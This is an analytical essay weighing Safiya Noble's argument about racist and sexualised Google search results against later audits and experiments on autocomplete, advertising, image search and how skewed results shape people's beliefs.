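The Next Web (2012) reported a change to Google's image search on 12 December. According to Scientific American's *Google Tweaks Image Search to Make Porn Harder to Find*, Google aimed to show no explicit results "unless a user is specifically searching for them", and people with ambiguous queries might have to be more specific. This is very nearly what Noble had asked for when she objected that nobody had to type "porn" to get it. Google added that image search now worked the same way as web search, which implies that web search already followed this rule. If it did, the results for Latina and Asian girls show that it did so inconsistently.

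### The advertisers' tool in 2020

The improvement in web search had not reached Keyword Planner, Google's tool for advertisers, by July 2020. When The Markup entered "Black girls", it got 435 suggestions. Google's filter marked 203 of them, or 47%, as "adult ideas".

Many of the other 232 also led to pornography. They included crude descriptions of sex acts and the name of a pornographic performer. The Markup doesn't say how many of the 232 were like this, but 15 would have been enough to make more than half of the 435 suggestions pornographic.

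The suggestions for "Latina girls", "Asian girls", "Black boys", "Latino boys" and "Asian boys" were also mostly pornographic. "White girls" and "White boys" returned no suggestions.

The results for boys complicate Noble's explanation. The Jezebel stereotype is about Black women, so it can't explain sexual suggestions about Asian boys. Pornographers' habit of sorting people by race fits all six searches better, though the older stereotypes may have helped create the demand for such pornography. Noble told The Markup that finding the same pattern for other groups made her worry that the problem ran very deep.

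The empty lists for white children are harder to interpret. The Markup concluded that Google's systems sexualised people of colour while exempting white people from any associations. But Google also shows an empty list when it has blocked a term. Perhaps somebody had already blocked "White girls" and "White boys" but overlooked the others, which would be unequal treatment of a different kind. Google did not explain the difference.

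Google spokesperson Suzanne Blackburn called the suggestions offensive and said the filters had not worked as intended. She said Google had removed the terms and was looking into how to stop this from happening again. She added that a suggestion in the tool didn't mean Google would have approved an advertisement that used it.

Shortly after The Markup contacted it, Google appears to have blocked suggestions for any term that combined a race or ethnicity with "girls" or "boys". This removed all the other suggestions along with the pornographic ones. A company selling books or hair products to Black teenagers, which used to have to pick through hundreds of mostly useless suggestions, now got none from the same search.

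Google had made a similar repair to its Photos service, which in 2015 was labelling pictures of Black people as gorillas. In 2018 *Wired* reported that Google had blocked images tagged as gorillas from the service's search results. Blocking was a reasonable emergency measure in both cases, but it doesn't train a system to distinguish a person from an animal, or a schoolgirl from a category of pornography.

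### Fewer explicit results for "latina teenager"

In 2019 the actress Natalie Morales searched for "Latina teen" to find images for a presentation. She wrote on Twitter that she had found only pornography, whereas "teen" by itself gave her "all the normal teenager stuff", and she called on Google to investigate. This was one person's search, but "teen" is a better comparison than "white girls" because people looking for ordinary pictures of teenagers do type it. The contrast therefore gives a fair idea of how adding "Latina" changed the results.

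In March 2022, Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Google's responsible AI team, told Reuters that explicit results had fallen by 30% over the past year for "latina teenager" and other queries related to ethnicity, sexual preference and gender. Reuters reported that results had also changed for "latina yoga instructor", "college dorm room" and two French queries containing the word for "lesbian".

Doshi said Google had used BERT, a language model, to better judge whether a searcher wanted sexual or general results. Google trained BERT to predict hidden words in ordinary sentences from the words on either side, so it represents a word differently depending on its neighbours. It can treat "latina yoga instructor" as a phrase about a person's job, where a cruder system might react to "latina" alone. But BERT learned from text that people had written, and could have absorbed the link between "Latina"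 and pornography from it. Google would presumably have needed further training data, such as human judgements about which queries are sexual, to get the result Doshi described.

The 30% is Google's own figure, and Google left most of what it measures undefined:

- what counts as an explicit result
- which queries it covers, and whether common ones count for more
- whether it covers web results, images or both, and how far down the page
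- which SafeSearch setting applied
- how many explicit results there were to begin with

These gaps matter because a 30% fall overall could leave some searches no better. Suppose Google measured ten queries that each had five explicit results on the first page, 50 in all. A 30% fall would still leave 35, whether Google removed one or two results from every page or cleaned up three pages completely and left the other seven unchanged. In the second case, someone who searched for one of those seven in 2022 would have seen no improvement.

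### Has the original search stayed clean?

The Markup appears to have done the most recent dated check of "Black girls" in ordinary search, in July 2020, and found links to nonprofit groups such as Black Girls Code and Black Girls Rock. This suggests that the 2012 repair lasted, although one check can't show what happened in the years between. Nobody seems to have published a dated repeat of Noble's 2011 searches in 2025 or 2026.

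Noble's searches would be easy to repeat, but the results could mislead. Google's SafeSearch filter now blurs explicit images by default, so a page could look cleaner than Noble's even if the ranking had not improved. A researcher would need to save the results with SafeSearch both off and on its default setting, and to save any AI Overview (the summary Google now often puts above the links) separately. The searches for Latina and Asian girls would be more informative than "black girls", because far fewer people have written about those searches.

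### Is the fault fundamental?

Noble calls algorithmic oppression "fundamental to the operating system of the web". An obvious objection is that pornography disappeared from the first page of results for "black girls" within a year after she saved a copy of the page. On this view, a fault Google can correct so quickly isn't fundamental.

This reply doesn't answer Noble, because she argues that Google can fix its results. In her book's first chapter, she rejects the suggestion in Google's notice that racist results are impossible to correct. She also cites Google's removal of neo-Nazi material in France and Germany as proof that it can act. She sees each repair as evidence that Google was responsible all along.

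"Fundamental" could also mean that the system produces such results when it works normally, and will keep doing so until Google changes how it runs search. If so, Google's repairs should fix what people have complained about and miss similar faults. Several repairs followed this pattern. In December 2016 a *Guardian* article drew attention to the suggestions "are Jews evil" and "are Muslims bad". According to The Forward's *Google Yanks 'Are Jews Evil?' Search Suggestion*, Google removed the first within hours of hearing about it, but the second was still appearing the following Monday. Search results still sexualised Latina girls after the results for Black girls improved, and Keyword Planner kept suggesting pornography for both groups.

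These cases are a biased sample, however, because reporters only write about the faults that Google missed. Even if Google fixed nine faults out of ten before anyone saw them, the public record would consist mostly of complaints followed by hurried repairs. To find out how often Google misses faults, a researcher would have to test queries that nobody had complained about.

Some of Google's repairs also went beyond a single query, at least by its own account. In the same month as the *Guardian* article, a page from a white supremacist site dropped down the results for a question about whether the Holocaust happened. The Forward's *Holocaust Denial Article No Longer in Google's Top Search Results* reports that Google said it had improved its algorithm and had not removed anything by hand. Some of the pages now above it were news articles about the controversy, so the publicity may have helped.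 The work with BERT is better evidence, because "college dorm room" doesn't name any group and a company that only answered complaints would have had little reason to look at it.

Whether such changes reach the cause depends on whether the cause is the data Google draws on or how Google uses it. BERT can't alter what pornographers write on their pages or what people click on, and the Keyword Planner test suggests that Google's data still linked "Black girls" to pornography in 2020. To protect a child who types two ordinary words, Google needs to require clearer signs that somebody wants pornography before showing it, and to apply that rule in every product that uses the data. It can do this without removing the link from the web.

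On this evidence, the fault could be corrected, and by 2022 Google had started correcting it for whole classes of queries. But Noble is right that it was more than a glitch, because it kept appearing in new places after Google knew about it. She doubted that most of Google's engineers knew which part of the code to fix. Blackburn told The Markup that a permanent, fully staffed team had been working on such problems for several years. That team either had not checked "Black girls" in Google's advertising tool or had seen the suggestions and left them there until a reporter asked about them.

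## Have larger audits found the same pattern?

In the summer of 2020, two researchers in Switzerland tested Google with 1,694 queries about groups of people (Urman and Makhortykh, 2022, *Foreign beauties want to meet you*). Most of these queries had probably never drawn a complaint. The researchers started with a British government list of nationalities and added regions ("Eastern European"), ethnic groups ("Black") and religions ("Muslim"), for a total of 242 group names. They then paired each name with seven words (people, women, men, females, males, girls and boys) to make queries such as "Afghan boys" and "Norwegian men".

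A script ran every query on nine days between 21 July and 5 August and saved the first page of results. It ran on two identical computers at once, one connected through Washington DC and the other through Dublin, and it shuffled the order of the queries each time because one search can affect the next. This produced about 30,000 pages, compared with the one page for which Noble had published a full count.

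Urman and Makhortykh chose Ireland and the United States because, among mainly English-speaking countries, Ireland ranked best for equality between men and women in 2020 and the United States ranked worst. Search companies often blame biased results on society's prejudices. If that were the whole explanation, the Irish results should have looked better than the American ones.

The script did not log in to Google. In trials, its results nearly matched those from a private browsing window but differed from those in the researchers' own logged-in browsers. Personalisation apparently still affected results in 2020, so signed-in users may have seen different pages.

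### Who the advertisers were after

Urman and Makhortykh first selected the queries that drew an average of at least one advertisement a day. The table shows how these queries divide among the seven words.

| Word in the query | United States | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| females | 49.4% | 47.7% |
| women | 21.3% | 26.2% |
| girls | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| males | 12.2% | 10.0% |
| men | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| boys | 0.6% | 0% |
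| people | 0% | 0% |

The three words for women and girls make up 83% of the American total and 88% of the Irish one. If the totals were spread evenly across all seven words, these three would make up 43%. Urman and Makhortykh describe the 83% and 88% as shares of the advertisements, but their table counts queries. The result was no better in Ireland than in the United States, though many of the same companies were advertising in both places.

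Over 90% of the advertisements led to dating sites or "mail-order bride" agencies, which charge men to put them in touch with women abroad. The rest covered subjects from medical treatment to charity work. The query "Ukrainian females" brought up the most advertisements, about seven a page in both countries, and queries about Russian, Asian, Chinese and Filipino women were also near the top. Even "Ukrainian males" mostly brought up offers to meet Ukrainian women. Queries about religious groups brought up no advertisements.

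Urman and Makhortykh tested whether advertisers had simply bought the most popular searches. Using Google Trends, which measures the relative popularity of searches, they compared each of the ten most advertised queries in each country with 28 random queries that drew no advertisements. They report that, with one exception, the advertised queries were consistently less popular. But seven of the twenty entries in their table were more popular than the typical comparison query, including "Russian women" in both countries. If advertisers had only followed popularity, nearly all twenty should have been more popular. The table therefore still supports a weaker conclusion, that popularity alone does not explain which searches drew advertisements.

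These findings support Noble's view that Google sells access to searches about women. A dating advertisement is much milder than the pornography she found, but someone who types "Ukrainian women" hasn't asked about marriage and may be writing a school report or looking for news about the country.

The findings fit Noble's account of race less well. Ukrainian and Russian women are mostly white, and the Jezebel stereotype doesn't apply to them. Urman and Makhortykh argue that the advertisers were selling men in richer countries a fantasy about women from poorer ones. This explains the list better than skin colour does.

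### Measuring sexualisation with word embeddings

The organic results ran to as many as 300,000 listings, far too many for two people to classify by hand as Noble had classified ten. Urman and Makhortykh instead measured the language of the results with word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and the method works roughly like this:

1. A program goes through all the text collected in one country and learns which words tend to appear near which others. It gives every word a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar company get similar lists.
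2. The researchers compare two words by calculating the cosine of the angle between their lists. A value near 1 means that the lists point in almost the same direction.
3. They take a word such as "gorgeous" and check whether it is closer to the words for women or to the words for men. A score above zero means women, and a score below zero means men.
4. For each group name, they count the descriptive words that are strongly associated with it and work out what share of these are sexual.

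Real embeddings use many numbers for each word, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the program gives "women" the list (4, 1), "men" the list (1, 4) and "gorgeous" the list (3, 1). The cosine of "gorgeous" and "women" is (4×3 + 1×1) / (√17 × √10), or about 1.00. For "gorgeous" and "men" it is (1×3 + 4×1) / (√17 × √10), or about 0.54. The difference, 0.46, is positive, so "gorgeous" leans towards women. (The published score also adjusts for how much such similarities vary.)

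For the fourth step, "Peruvian" had 42 strong associations in the American results, 17 of them sexual, so its sexualisation ratio is 17/42, or 0.40.

### What the organic results contained

Most of the words about sex, looks and dating, including "sexy" and "gorgeous", leaned towards women in both countries. A few, including "athletic", "erotic" and "porn", leaned strongly towards men. The result for "porn" could come from pornography that shows men or from articles about men who watch it, and the score can't separate the two.

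The differences between nationalities are less clear than Urman and Makhortykh suggest. They conclude that Google sexualised women from Eastern Europe and the poorer parts of the world more than women from rich Western countries. The twenty group names with the most sexual associations in the American results include Peruvian, Ukrainian, Moroccan and Colombian, as expected, but also Dutch, Danish and Scottish. The first three names on the Irish list are Luxembourger, Dutch and Scandinavian. "Luxembourger" has the highest ratio of all, at 0.52, perhaps because a rare word gets an unreliable list of numbers. In their full article, they mention such exceptions and say the pattern is clearest in the advertisements. *Searching for (and Finding) Neocolonial Fantasies*, a short conference paper (Urman and Makhortykh, 2022), leaves the exceptions out.

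The ratio also covers each group name as a whole, not just the women of that group, because the text includes results for "Peruvian men" and "Peruvian people". To connect the ratio to gender, Urman and Makhortykh compared group names that leaned towards women with those that leaned towards men. In the American results, 39% of the names that leaned towards women had a very high ratio (above 22.2%), and none of the names that leaned towards men did. The gap was much smaller in the Irish results, at 37% against 24%.

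A method that compares words can't tell a page that demeans women from one that objects to demeaning them. Urman and Makhortykh run into this problem when they quote an article's title as an example of the "colonial fantasies" in the results. The title includes both a sexual myth about Asian women and a statement that the article dispels it. Noble's close reading would have caught this, which is a good reason to combine the two methods.

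### Did advertising spill over into the organic results?

Noble claims that advertising helps drive content up the organic results. Urman and Makhortykh tested something close to this by listing the sites that advertised regularly (43 in the American data and 51 in the Irish) and checking how often those sites appeared in the organic results.

| | Queries with regular advertisements | Other queries |
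|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9% of organic links | 2.3% of organic links |
| Ireland | 0.06% | 0.05% |

The American difference is unlikely to be due to sampling chance, while the Irish one is negligible. Urman and Makhortykh call this preliminary evidence of a connection and suggest that too few people in Ireland may click on advertisements to affect the ranking.

The American figures have a simpler explanation. Dating agencies write pages about Ukrainian women and also buy advertisements on searches for them, so Google's ranking system would treat their pages as relevant to those searches even if it ignored who advertised. A better test would compare a site's organic rank before and after it started to advertise. The result neither confirms nor refutes Noble's claim.

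At 2.9%, one of these advertisers' sites appears in the organic results about once in every three or four pages. Wikipedia and YouTube each had almost four times as many links. Bride agencies that didn't advertise regularly would add to the total, but the typical page in 2020 still had far fewer such results than the five in ten that Noble counted in 2011.

### "Black girls" in the summer of 2020

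The 1,694 queries included "Black girls", so this audit also repeats Noble's original search, and it seems to be the latest published study to do so. Urman and Makhortykh report that sexualised results had disappeared from the first page, which they call laudable, and they argue that Google should do the same for other groups. They give no count for this query, but their data include 18 copies of the page, from nine days and two countries, which are much better evidence of a lasting fix than a single check.

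They found that ethnic and religious names in general, including "Black" and "Muslim", had comparatively few strong associations with sexual words, and concluded that sexualisation was more closely tied to nationality than to ethnicity or religion. This is weaker evidence about Black women, because "Black" is a common word with many uses, from clothes to coffee, and its list of numbers averages over all of them. "Latina", which refers only to women, is among the twenty most sexualised names in both countries. That fits the complaints about searches for Latina girls and teenagers, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that ethnicity hardly mattered.

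Google had repaired the organic results for Black women and girls that Noble made famous, but the advertising around them had changed less. An international dating site with "Afro" in its name had the most advertisements in both countries, with 463 in the American data and 404 in the Irish. In the same month, The Markup found that Google's own tool for advertisers still suggested pornographic search terms for "Black girls".

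### The same women in two languages

Urman and Makhortykh left out pictures, where the next audit found its largest differences. *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021), an investigation by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), covers more than 20,000 images and websites. DW's reporters searched for women of many nationalities and ran the pictures through Cloud Vision SafeSearch, a Google program that tags images as likely to be "racy". Google's definition includes skimpy or sheer clothing, provocative poses and close-ups of sensitive body parts.

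The program tagged over 40% of the pictures of Brazilian and Dominican women, compared with 4% for American women and 5% for German women. The reporters also searched the titles of the pages the pictures came from for words such as "marry", "dating" and "hottest", then checked the matches by hand. Of the first 100 results for "Ukrainian women", 61 led to pages that presented women as objects, compared with 16 for German women and 6 for French women.

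The tagging program may itself be biased. Such a program learns what "racy" means from pictures that people have labelled, and if those people judged a bikini on a Brazilian woman more harshly than one on a German woman, its tags will reflect that. DW notes that this program had already produced racist results in other tests. The reporters looked at every picture it had tagged and decided the results were still useful.

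The reporters checked only the pictures the program had tagged as racy, so they could not have found racy pictures it missed. Suppose 20 of 100 pictures are racy for each of two nationalities, and the program tags all 20 for the first but only 8 for the second. Every tag would be correct, yet the results would show 20 against 8 for groups that are really equal. Missed pictures could have made the gap between Brazilian and American women look larger than it was, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, since the program would have had to miss more than 35 racy pictures in every 100 pictures of American women.

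DW's best comparison largely avoids the problem. The program tagged 41 of 100 pictures for "Brazilian women", but only 9 of 100 for "mulheres brasileiras", the same phrase in Portuguese. A prejudice about Brazilians should affect both counts. The reporters found similar gaps for other nationalities.

An earlier study helps explain why language matters so much. Magno, Araújo and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes in Search Engine Results*, collected up to 100 pictures per query for "woman", "beautiful woman" and "ugly woman", translated into the languages of 42 countries, and used digital fingerprints to identify copies. Countries had many pictures in common if they shared a language and almost none if they didn't, because Google finds a picture mostly through the text of the page around it. An English query for Brazilian women therefore draws on what people write about them in English, often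 for foreign men, while a Portuguese query draws on what Brazilians and other Portuguese speakers write.

When Magno and colleagues restricted the search to sites from the searcher's own country, the overlap nearly vanished, and the share of Black women rose for almost every query in Nigeria, South Africa and Zambia. Foreign pages had been displacing local ones, which is the kind of evidence that Herbert Schiller's version of cultural imperialism requires and that Noble's "black girls" page could not provide.

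Google told DW that its results included explicit or troubling content, that this reflected prejudices on the web, and that it affected women and women of colour most. It said it was working on "scalable solutions". A year later, it announced the 30% fall in explicit results for queries such as "latina teenager", but nobody seems to have repeated DW's searches to check whether the pictures of Brazilian women had also improved.

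### "Beautiful woman" and "ugly woman"

Much of the other research concerns biases that have little to do with sex. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 algorithm audits, 25 of them about search, and called for more work on people who belong to two groups at once, such as Black women. Noble's query was about such a group, but most of the larger audits vary only one thing at a time.

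One audit that does combine race and gender makes a fairer comparison than Noble's image searches for "beautiful" and "ugly". Araújo, Meira and Almeida (2016), in *Identifying Stereotypes in the Online Perception of Physical Attractiveness*, searched for "beautiful woman" and "ugly woman" in the languages of 42 countries and took the top 50 pictures for each. A face-recognition program then estimated the race and age of each woman pictured alone.

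| Average share of pictures on Google | "Beautiful woman" | "Ugly woman" |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 84% | 65% |
| Asian women | 14% | 15% |
| Black women | 2% | 19% |

Black women were eight times as common among Google's "ugly" pictures as among its "beautiful" ones. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, showed a similar pattern, with Black women in 3% of the "beautiful" pictures and 16% of the "ugly" ones. Most of the "ugly" pictures still showed white women, so the search didn't simply return pictures of Black women. The larger fault may be that Black women hardly appeared among the "beautiful" pictures.

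Araújo and colleagues report a negative stereotype of Black women in 36 of the 42 countries (86%), but this overstates the result. They say they used the usual standard, under which chance alone would produce a false alarm 5% of the time, but the cut-off they applied would produce one about 20% of the time. With the usual cut-off, their figures show the stereotype in 29 countries (69%).

Countries with the same language get many of the same pictures, so these 29 findings are not really separate. Iraq and Saudi Arabia have identical scores for all three races, probably because Google returned the same set of pictures for both. Counting languages instead of countries would be safer, but an eightfold difference in the averages is still hard to dismiss.

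### Arrest advertisements and people's names

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, found that a search for her own name brought up an advertisement suggesting she had been arrested. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records about people and had no arrest record for her. A search for "Kristen Sparrow" brought up no advertisement from the company, although it did have an arrest record under that name.

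Sweeney (2013) turned these examples into an audit in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, which later became the starting point for Chamberlain's interview with Noble. She chose 63 first names that earlier researchers had found, or she had noticed, were much more common among either Black or white Americans, and collected 2,184 full names of real people with those first names. Where she could find photographs, 88% of people with Black-identifying names appeared to be Black, and 96% of those with white-identifying names appeared to be white. In September and October 2012, she searched for each full name once on Google and once on the website of the news agency Reuters, which carried ads supplied by Google.

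| | Black-identifying names | White-identifying names |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters: the company's ads with the word "arrest" | 291 of 488 (60%) | 308 of 638 (48%) |
| Google: the company's ads suggesting an arrest | 335 of 366 (92%) | 53 of 66 (80%) |

Chance would produce gaps this large less than once in a hundred tries on Google and less than once in a thousand on Reuters. Sweeney also compares the gaps with an American regulators' rule for hiring, under which an employer may have to answer for discrimination if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. If a neutral advertisement counts as success, the lower rate was 40% of the higher on Google and 77% on Reuters.

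The percentages understate the difference on Google because they leave out names that drew no advertisement from the company. Sweeney's list had 835 Black-identifying names and 1,349 white-identifying ones. If no name drew the same company's advertisement twice, about 40% of the Black-identifying names brought up an advertisement suggesting an arrest, compared with 4% of the white-identifying ones.

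The pattern had exceptions. "Dustin", a mostly white name, drew the word "arrest" in 81% of the company's advertisements on Reuters, while "Imani", a mostly Black name, drew neutral wording in 75%. The company told Sweeney that it had given Google the same wording for groups of last names, regardless of first name. If so, people may have clicked on the arrest wording more often when the name sounded Black, and Google's system may have learned from those clicks. Or the company might have bid on different names from the start. Either way, Google delivered the advertisements and earned money when people clicked.

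This is probably the clearest evidence from these audits for Noble's claim that advertising on Google could harm Black people in particular. The harm is also easier to trace than the harm from a stereotype, because an employer who looks up a job applicant sees the suggestion next to that person's name.

### Suggestions about twelve groups

Noble's autocomplete searches covered three groups, while the linguists Paul Baker and Amanda Potts covered twelve in *Why do white people have thin lips?*, published in 2013. They typed the beginnings of questions, such as "why do black" and "should jews", into Google and sorted the 2,690 suggested questions by the quality each one mentioned.

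Baker (2013), in *In the press*, reports that Google's autocomplete suggestions contained more negative stereotypes about black people, gay people and men than about most other groups. Noble would expect this for black people and gay people, but the result for men is a surprise. The suggestions also linked white people, surprisingly, with questions about sexual attitudes, and Muslims and Jews with questions about their appearance or behaviour. Autocomplete therefore repeated prejudices about many groups, including dominant ones, but it didn't sexualise them in the way that the "black girls" page did.

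The study is good evidence of what people typed, but some people may have clicked on suggested questions they had never thought of before. HuffPost's *Google Instant Perpetuates Stereotypes, Study Finds* reports that Baker and Potts thought a frequent question would attract clicks once Google suggested it, and so stay on the list. Baker doesn't claim that everyone who sees such a question comes to believe the stereotype, and he proposed letting users flag offensive suggestions for removal. A German court went further that May and said Google must make sure its suggestions were not offensive or defamatory, according to CASS's *Beyond ‘auto-complete search forms’* (2013), Potts's note on the reaction to the study.

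### When a query doesn't mention people

Noble's searches for "doctor" and "professor style" suggested that Google treats white people as the default. *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa, 2021) tested the same idea by auditing pictures of artificial intelligence, a subject that has no race. On 27 February 2020, the team had 200 simulated users search for "artificial intelligence" on six search engines at the same time. Using many simulated users matters because search engines shuffle their results, so two people can get different pictures for the same query at the same moment. Two researchers then classified the top 30 pictures from each engine by hand.

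All of Google's top ten images gave AI human features, such as a robot's face or a glowing brain. Many of these had no identifiable race. When a picture suggested a race, it was almost always white, and only Baidu and Yandex, the leading Chinese and Russian engines, showed anyone who was clearly not white. However, the researchers counted robots made of white plastic as white, and designers may choose that color for reasons unrelated to race, as they do for refrigerators. The finding is therefore more convincing for the pictures of human developers and users.

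None of the top pictures sexualised AI, even though films often present female robots that way. The paper suggests that search companies had become more alert to gender bias than to racial bias. Another possible reason is that the websites Google favours for this subject, such as those of universities and news organisations, don't publish sexual pictures of robots.

### How researchers audit Google now

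More recent audits have covered other subjects and services. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (2025) compares male and female professors by collecting the first 100 Google results for each professor's name. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (2026) studies autocomplete with a method that involves entering Google's suggestions as new queries to see what they lead to. *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions* (2024) looks at YouTube because most earlier work on suggestions had studied Google Search.

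The fullest recent example is *Invisible in Search?* (Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova, 2025), which examined pictures of Holocaust victims in search results. The researchers searched for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims" in the local languages of 35 countries. They routed each search through the relevant country, confirmed that the connection appeared to come from there, and cleared the browser every time. They collected 4,381 pictures. They used one program to estimate the sex, age and facial expression of each person shown, and an AI model to identify pictures of atrocities, such as people in a camp or on their way to one. They had first tested the model against pictures that an expert had labelled by hand.

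The researchers also explained what they expected to find, and most of their expectations were wrong. Museums and newspapers have often used women and children to represent the victims, so they expected Google to do the same, but only about 40% of the people in the pictures were women and 14% were children. They expected most pictures to show victims outside the camps and deportations, but 76% showed an atrocity. They thought gender equality in a country might affect how many women appeared, but found no sign that it did. The one expectation that partly held was that women would look happier than men, and that difference was small.

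The large number of faces makes these percentages look more precise than they are. The analysis covers about 36,000 faces, an average of eight per picture, so one photograph of a crowded camp counts far more than a portrait. The researchers also did not check that everyone shown was a victim. Some were probably guards, or politicians at a ceremony.

The audit still matters to anyone who wants to repeat Noble's searches, because its results varied widely by place. Every picture from the Hebrew search in Israel showed people, but fewer than 60% did for Sweden and Croatia, so a search from one town in Illinois could easily mislead. The audit also shows that a stereotype common in a culture doesn't always reach the top of Google's results, so researchers need to count the results before concluding that it has.

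### The audits compared with Noble's claims

The dates below are those of the searches where the researchers give them, and otherwise of publication.

| Query type | Date | Groups | Result | Bearing on Noble's argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group names, advertisements (Urman and Makhortykh) | July–August 2020 | 242 national, regional, ethnic and religious groups | Over 80% of the queries with regular ads were about women, and over 90% of the ads were for dating or brides | Supports her on women and advertising, narrows her on race |
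| Group names, organic results (Urman and Makhortykh) | July–August 2020 | The same 242 groups | Most sexual words leaned towards women; "Black girls" no longer returned sexualised pages | Supports her on gender, contradicts any claim that the original fault persisted |
| Images of women by nationality (DW) | Published 2021 | Women of many nationalities | 41 of 100 pictures racy in English, 9 in Portuguese | Supports her, but shows that language matters |
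| Images for "beautiful woman" and "ugly woman" (Araújo and colleagues) | Published 2016 | Asian, Black and white women in 42 countries | Black women were 2% of "beautiful" and 19% of "ugly" pictures | Supports her |
| Personal names, advertisements (Sweeney) | September–October 2012 | Black-identifying and white-identifying names | 92% of one company's ads on Google suggested an arrest for Black-identifying names, 80% for white-identifying ones | Supports her on race and advertising, but not on sexualisation |
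| Autocomplete questions (Baker and Potts) | Published 2013 | 12 social groups | Black people, gay people and men drew the most negative stereotypes | Narrows her, because a dominant group was among the worst affected |
| Images of AI (Makhortykh and colleagues) | February 2020 | White and non-white, male and female figures | Figures with a race were almost always white, and none was sexualised | Supports her on whiteness as the default, narrows her on sexualisation |
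| Images of Holocaust victims (Makhortykh and colleagues) | Published 2025 | Men, women and children, searched from 35 countries | About 40% of the people shown were women, and most of the expected stereotypes did not appear | Narrows her, because common stereotypes don't always reach the results |

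## Do skewed results change what people believe?

The audits counted what search engines showed. Noble goes further and infers that such results harm Black women and girls, partly by shaping how other people see them, but she did not test anyone's beliefs before and after a search. Other researchers have run such tests, mostly with pictures of people at work, and found that seeing a skewed page once can change the answers people give soon afterwards. The effect seems to be much larger when people know little about the subject.

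### Familiar and unfamiliar jobs

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) began *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* with an audit. In July 2013 they downloaded Google's top 100 pictures for each of 96 occupations, kept the 45 occupations with usable pictures, and compared the share of women shown with official American employment figures. The two matched fairly well. For a job in which half the workers were women, about 45% of the pictures would show women. In some cases, the way the pictures showed women was a bigger problem. Searches for construction workers returned sexualised caricatures of women who almost certainly didn't do the job, a milder case of what Noble found when she searched for "black girls".

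To measure the effect on beliefs, Kay and colleagues asked Americans what share of the workers in an occupation were women. Two weeks later they showed the same people a page of eight pictures, with the mix of men and women altered, and asked again. On what appear to be a little over 200 answers, they fitted this equation:

later estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × earlier estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the pictures

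Someone who first guessed that women made up 30% of an occupation would guess about 31% after seeing only men and 38% after seeing only women. The most extreme change to the page therefore moved the estimate by seven percentage points. Kay and colleagues found that Google showed 45% women where 50% would have been accurate, a skew that would move the estimate by about a third of a point. They suggest that such effects could build up over years, as some researchers believe happens with television, but they tested a single page.

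Effects were much larger for jobs that people had barely heard of. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 Americans mock Google pages for four obscure occupations, including peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Men made up 90% of the people pictured on some pages and half on others. Participants then said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job. They chose a woman 31% of the time after a page of mostly men and 58% after a balanced page. When they had to choose between a male and a female applicant, they were about 25 percentage points more likely to hire the woman after seeing the balanced page.

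Before the experiment, most people already assumed that these workers were men. The male-dominated pages did not significantly strengthen that assumption, but the balanced pages weakened it. In a second experiment, with 137 people, pages of mostly men did push answers further towards men, and pages with 70% women pushed them towards women. In a third, with 128 people, hiring choices also followed the gender balance of the pictures.

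The hiring task was artificial because participants chose between two photographs, while a real employer would also have a CV and an interview. Participants were also sensible to learn something from the pages, since a person who knows nothing about perukers and sees men in nine of ten pictures has reason to guess that perukers are usually men.

The two studies measured different things, so their figures can't be compared directly, but the contrast fits Noble's worry about people who have little contact with a group and learn about it from a search engine. However, few American adults know as little about Black girls as about perukers, so the "black girls" page would probably have had a smaller effect than the one measured for perukers.

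People's choices may also help keep search results skewed. When Kay and colleagues asked participants to pick a picture for an imaginary business presentation, they tended to choose someone of the sex that dominates the job, even after accounting for how professional each picture looked. If a search engine learns from choices like these, it will rank stereotypical pictures higher. Vlasceanu and Amodio describe a similar cycle. In searches for "person" from 37 countries, and later 52, they found that the pictures showed more men in countries with greater gender inequality (a correlation of about 0.5). They argue that inequality shapes the results, the results shape people's decisions, and those decisions maintain the inequality. They tested parts of this cycle separately but didn't follow the whole cycle in a real labour market.

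### Do words work like pictures?

The page Noble saved in 2011 was a list of text links, so it matters whether text affects people as pictures do. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Online images amplify gender bias*. They collected Google's top 100 pictures for each of 3,495 kinds of people, such as nurses and neighbours, and measured gender balance on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). For the 2,986 categories they could also measure in news text, the average was 0.14 in the pictures and 0.03 in the text. The pictures also overrepresented men in occupations, at 0.15 compared with 0.08 in official employment figures.

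They then recruited a nationally representative sample of Americans, 423 of whom finished the task. Participants searched the real Google and rated which sex they associated with each of 22 occupations. One group searched for pictures of the occupations, another searched for descriptions of them in Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. The picture group gave more strongly gendered ratings, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The text group's ratings were almost identical to the control group's.

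This doesn't necessarily count against Noble, because a news story about doctors often doesn't mention anyone's sex, so many of the texts gave readers nothing to learn a stereotype from. The listings on the 2011 page, by contrast, named a group and described it in crude sexual terms. When Guilbeault and colleagues compared only the pictures and texts that showed or mentioned a person's sex, the average strength of the ratings was 0.41 after pictures and 0.35 after text. Pictures still had more effect, but the gap doesn't show that gendered text had none.

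This is apparently also the only experiment discussed here that tested people again days later. Guilbeault and colleagues used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the arts. Three days after the searches, only the picture group still showed more bias than the control group. The researchers call these results suggestive, because psychologists dispute how reliable the test is and the scores had varied between their own two studies. They report no follow-up for the ratings they trusted more.

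### Experiments that included race

Noble was concerned about Black girls who look themselves up as well as outsiders. In *An Image of Society*, Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021) come closer than most to addressing her concern about the girls. They showed people pictures of workers in an occupation and asked whether they would feel they belonged in it. The proportions of women and of people of colour in the pictures both affected people's reactions, as did the viewer's own race and gender. An average over all viewers could therefore hide a strong effect on the people a page leaves out.

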